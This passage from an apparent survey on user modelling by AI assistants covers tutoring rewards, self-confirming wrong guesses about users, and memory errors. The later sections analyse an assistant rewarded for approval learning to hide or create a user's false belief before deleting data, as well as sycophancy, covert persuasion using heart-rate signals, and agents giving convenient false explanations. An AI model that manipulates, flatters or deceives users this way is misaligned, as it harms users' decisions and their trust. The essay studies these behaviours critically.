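*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a teacher model on how much its student improves. The student is a smaller language model with a mathematics problem it can't reliably solve. The teacher tutors it over several turns, and the reward is the student's accuracy after tutoring minus its accuracy without tutoring.

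Simulated students tend to benefit from the same explanations, which would leave the teacher no reason to adapt. Xu and colleagues therefore gave most of the students a preference, such as wanting to know why a step is valid or to see one step demonstrated. A filter blocks any message that reveals the final answer or doesn't suit the student's preference, and the student then tells the teacher what was wrong with it.

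| Teacher | Average accuracy of students |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Untrained model | 48.6% |
| Trained on students with no preference | 52.0% |
| Trained on students with varied preferences | 69.0% |

The teacher trained on varied students also did better with preferences that weren't in its training. Students who wanted to know why a step was valid reached 77.1% with this teacher, compared with 54.4% with the untrained model.

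The teacher could easily work out what each student needed, though, because a blocked message produced a reply such as "Tell me the step-by-step plan." A confused person often can't say what kind of explanation would help. The filter also controlled which messages reached the student, so part of the gain comes from learning to satisfy the filter. In a separate study, people preferred the trained teacher's responses to the untrained model's in 79.6% of comparisons, but they were judging the teaching rather than learning from it.

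### Whether the explanation is true of the system

An explanation can suit the listener and still misdescribe how the system reached its decision. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, checked eight studies, including the scout game, against seven criteria for good explanations. None examined whether what the robot told people matched its internal reasoning, and none reported how many interactions succeeded and failed. Only two had at least 100 participants.

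The scoring was crude. Any study with human participants got credit for concise and believable explanations, and any study with 100 participants got credit for robust and reproducible ones. But the gap Bauer and colleagues found is serious, because ratings of helpfulness or satisfaction can't reveal that an explanation people like is inaccurate. X-ToM's test of justified trust partly guards against this problem. If X-ToM's bubbles had given people a false picture of how the vision program works, their predictions about new photographs would probably have been worse.

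## When the user model is wrong or is used against the user

An assistant can harm the database user by misjudging what the user believes, or by judging it correctly and exploiting it. Better inference helps with the first problem but can make the second worse, because an assistant with an accurate user model can also tell which of the user's mistakes it would benefit from leaving uncorrected.

### How a wrong guess confirms itself

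A wrong guess about a user can prevent an AI agent from getting the evidence that would correct it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from 2023. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers changed its internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who could afford a direct flight would then never pick one, so the chatbot would never get that evidence against its estimate.

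The error grows if the agent also ignores that it hid the alternatives. Suppose the database assistant estimates a 60% chance that a user prefers deleting old databases to archiving them, so it offers only deletion. Users who prefer deletion accept 90% of the time. Users who prefer archiving accept 70% of the time because they need the space and see no other option, but they would choose deletion only 20% of the time if they saw both options. The table uses these invented numbers to compare an assistant that interprets each acceptance as if both options had been visible with one that accounts for the hidden option.

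| Acceptances in a row | Ignores the hidden option | Accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 87% | 66% |
| 2 | 97% | 71% |
| 3 | 99% | 76% |

About a third of the users who would rather archive would accept three times in a row. The first assistant would then assign a 99% probability to the wrong preference, and the probability would still be 94% after the user asked for archiving. The second assistant learns little from acceptances, so it has a reason to offer both options. If it had offered both at the start and the user had picked archiving, its probability for the wrong preference would have dropped from 60% to 16%.

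### Unsupported guesses

Language models make many guesses that could start this process. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then set the models tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about users had no real support in the facts. The rate was 27% for presents and 58% for apartments.

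These figures count unsupported claims, which may still be true, and describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires making things up. The models did far better when asked to list what they could infer and link it to evidence, with only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences wrong. The models could often distinguish guesses from facts, but they didn't keep them separate while writing.

A wrong guess does more damage once the agent stores it in memory. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 started with three facts and had stored 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept that entry after round 7, when the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The pilot had only two invented users, and its prompt instructed the models to keep earlier entries, so it probably overstates how fast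 errors accumulate. Still, no model withdrew a guess because the user had contradicted it.

Memories from real accounts look better supported. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people. A language model judged that 77% stated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% followed logically from it, and 9% had weak or no support. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded the reasonable but unconfirmed guess that the user likes Nirvana.

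Users can spot other errors. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people inferences that a language model had drawn from their ChatGPT histories. The participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and 10% as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the language model had treated a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant. In another, the participant wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time," because the language model had inferred a habit from a single request.

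A wrong user model can be worse than none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals did better than generic ones in only one of two studies.

Designers can watch for signs that the user model may be wrong. An obvious one is a user who keeps making the same correction. Others are a confident estimate based on only one or two messages, an entry that stays in the model after being contradicted, and growing confidence in a guess when the agent has offered only options that fit it.

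### What happens when approval is the reward

Now suppose the assistant has the user right: they want to keep the records and wrongly believe there is a backup. As before, deleting looks worth 2 to this user but is really worth −3, and archiving is worth 1 either way. Let the assistant's reward $R$ give weight $w$ to how good the outcome looks to the user and the rest to how good it is:

$$R = w\,V_{\text{looks}} + (1-w)\,V_{\text{is}}$$

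Correcting the mistake and archiving earns 1 whatever the weight $w$. Deleting the database without comment earns $5w - 3$, which is more than 1 if $w$ is above 0.8. An assistant trained mainly on approval would therefore learn not to correct the false belief. It could also gain by creating a false belief, because telling an informed user that a backup exists would raise the apparent value of deleting from −3 to 2.

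The coadaptive alignment proposal of Tsoi and colleagues rewards an agent for the user's satisfaction as well as for progress on the task. They predict that satisfaction will depend on what the user expects, and suggest that an agent might sometimes exceed low expectations to pleasantly surprise the user. But an agent could lower those expectations first, for instance by saying that archiving takes ten hours when it takes six.

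Tsoi and colleagues propose a limit on how fast an agent may change a user's trust, but they haven't tested it, and it wouldn't stop an agent that manipulated people slowly. They also suggest a penalty for reducing the user's autonomy, but they haven't built it.

### Sycophancy

Information about a user can make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user too readily or flatters them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people. They had models give advice on personal disputes, with and without these conversations as context, and checked whether the advice placed any blame on the person asking.

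A memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, which suggests that part of the effect comes from long conversations in general.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations moved about 0.25 to 0.5 points towards the user's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views correctly. Some users may welcome this, but they would have trouble noticing what the explanations left out.

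### Persuasion

An agent can also use personal information to change a user's mind. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In some conversations, it secretly received their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants learned of this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

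It isn't clear that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. When given the signals and instructions, it also asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which might have made it more persuasive whatever the signals were. Wei and colleagues note that earlier research on tailored messages had mixed results, and that some large studies found little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

Persuasion may not require a good user model. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview had to choose facts that would persuade a target. It easily outperformed people when told what the target knew and wanted, but did worse than people when it had to find out. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports the same weakness in a later model, o3, but o3 still matched or beat people at persuading real human targets.

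The largest field test suggests that the opportunity to persuade matters more. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. Even with changes to the platform that encouraged economic topics, 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

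This is reassuring about covert political campaigns, but less so about the database assistant, because its user brings up the subject, asks for help and is ready to act on the answer.

### Explanations that convince but are false

Model reconciliation could produce false explanations that are shorter than the true ones if it dropped its rule against asserting falsehoods. Chakraborti and colleagues raised the possibility of such deception in 2017. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked whether an agent should ever lie in this way. In one of their scenarios, a searcher in a damaged building takes a winding route because rubble blocks the direct one. A teammate with an old map asks why. The true explanation has to list every blockage, but the searcher could justify the route just as well with one false statement, that a certain door is blocked.

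The argument for lying is that the two teammates share a goal, messages take time, and the time saved could save lives. When 147 people judged this and similar deceptions, they tended to be clearly for or against. They judged robots and humans similarly for misleading a person, and were more accepting when a robot was misled. Support for the false explanation disappeared when participants heard that a human teammate would find out, which is a fairly good reason not to give it. Some support remained when the teammate was a robot.

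Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the agent to a doctor who hides bad news for the patient's own good. The comparison also raises objections. A patient who lacks the facts can't properly consent to treatment. Placebos depend on trust, which erodes as people learn about the deception, a harm the philosopher Sissela Bok calls cumulative. This harm would matter more for an assistant that someone uses every day than for an agent used in a single rescue. A doctor also usually aims to make the patient independent again, whereas an assistant's relationship with its user may have no such end.

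Lying can also cause practical problems. The search checks only that the current plan looks right, but the listener goes on believing the lie. A teammate who believes the door is blocked may avoid it later, when it is the quickest way out.

An agent can also give false explanations even if no one programmed it to lie. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns that if an agent learns what to say without an explicit model of the user's beliefs, it may end up giving whatever explanations people find satisfying.

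These are good reasons to restrict explanations to true statements. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes honest systems, which avoid asserting what they don't believe, from truthful ones, which avoid stating falsehoods. Truthfulness also covers negligence. An assistant that wrongly says a backup exists, having never searched for one, may be honest but isn't truthful. Truthfulness is also easier to enforce, because an outsider can check a statement against the facts without knowing what the system believed.

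True statements can still mislead. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a minimal explanation can be a lie by omission if it relies on the user's false beliefs to stay short. The user who hears only that there is no backup may agree to archive while still expecting it to take an hour. A truthful assistant would at least have to answer correctly if the user asked what else might change their mind.

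### The privacy of inferred states

An accurate inference can be unwelcome even if the agent never misuses it. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants thought 14% of the inferences they considered accurate weren't worth the system knowing. These included inferences about the families of people who used ChatGPT mainly for work. Participants' average comfort with the AI platform using an inference was 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included sensitive inferences, so the percentages don't describe inferences in general.

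Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the ChatGPT memories. About half of the memories described a mental state, most often a desire, and 7% contained information in specially protected categories such as health. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked.

The database assistant needs to track the user's false belief for only a few minutes. It has no obvious need to keep a record until next year that the user was careless about backups, and an employer might be very interested in reading that record.

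### Letting users see and correct the model

Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Simple classifiers called linear probes read these estimates from the chatbot's internal activations. If the user changes one, the program shifts the activations $x$ along a learned direction $v$, with strength $N$:

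$$x' = x + N v$$

Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the estimates that participants could check were 78% accurate. Over whole conversations, the estimates were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%). Participants wanted to see the estimates and used the controls to uncover bias. For example, some women got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Many participants trusted the chatbot more when its estimates were right. This is a step towards justified trust, although most participants were students or researchers.

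A later interface, from *Neural Transparency* (2025), showed people who were designing a chatbot which personality traits to expect from it. They trusted the system more, but the display didn't change their behaviour as the researchers had hoped. This is a reason not to judge dashboards by how much people like them.

Current memory features offer less control. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained about inaccurate memories and asked for a way to correct them. Gena recommends showing uncertainty and letting users contest the system's inferences, but hasn't tested this.

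A dashboard that shows users what the agent thinks they believe lets them correct the agent's mistakes about them, but even a perfect one wouldn't reveal their own mistakes about the world. If it showed the entry "believes there is a backup", the database user would confirm it, because they do believe it. The dashboard would also have to show, next to that entry, that the assistant found no backup.

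### Storing less

Sun and colleagues propose labelling each stored entry as stated by the user, inferred from named evidence, or generated without evidence, and treating entries without evidence as hypotheses. Models had a low error rate when they had to cite evidence, which suggests this could work. But the labels need an outside check, because Qwen3-8B flagged only 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the independent judge flagged 49%.

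Dash and colleagues tried to keep personal information from reaching the memory. Their system rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer revealed sensitive information about the user. It is less clear how much is lost in the rewriting, since similarity in meaning to the original messages averaged only 0.38 to 0.59, depending on the model and method, where 1 would be identical.

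Rewriting a user's message can also remove the information the assistant most needs. Suppose a user wrongly believes a database is backed up and writes, "Delete the old database, it's backed up anyway." The rewritten message might be "How do I delete a database?", which hides the false belief from the assistant. For this user, it would be better if the assistant used the whole message and forgot the belief once the task was done.

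### Rewarding understanding instead of agreement

Rewarding an agent for inferring the user's beliefs correctly would reduce wrong guesses, and a reward of this kind helped in BASIS. It wouldn't prevent manipulation, which works better with accurate guesses. Theory-of-mind training has also lowered a small model's safety and ethics scores. The reward also has to depend on whether the user ends up understanding the situation. CX-ToM and Sherpa both reward a version of this understanding by testing what the user or student can do after the explanation, but neither study measured sycophancy or manipulation.

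Another option is to collect approval later. Once the database user knew the records were gone for good, they would rate the silent deletion −3 instead of 2, and the assistant would no longer gain by it. But they might not find out for months. The assistant could instead ask, before deleting anything, how the user would recover a record next year, and count their approval only if they answer correctly. Someone who really wants the records gone could easily give the correct answer, which is that they couldn't recover it.
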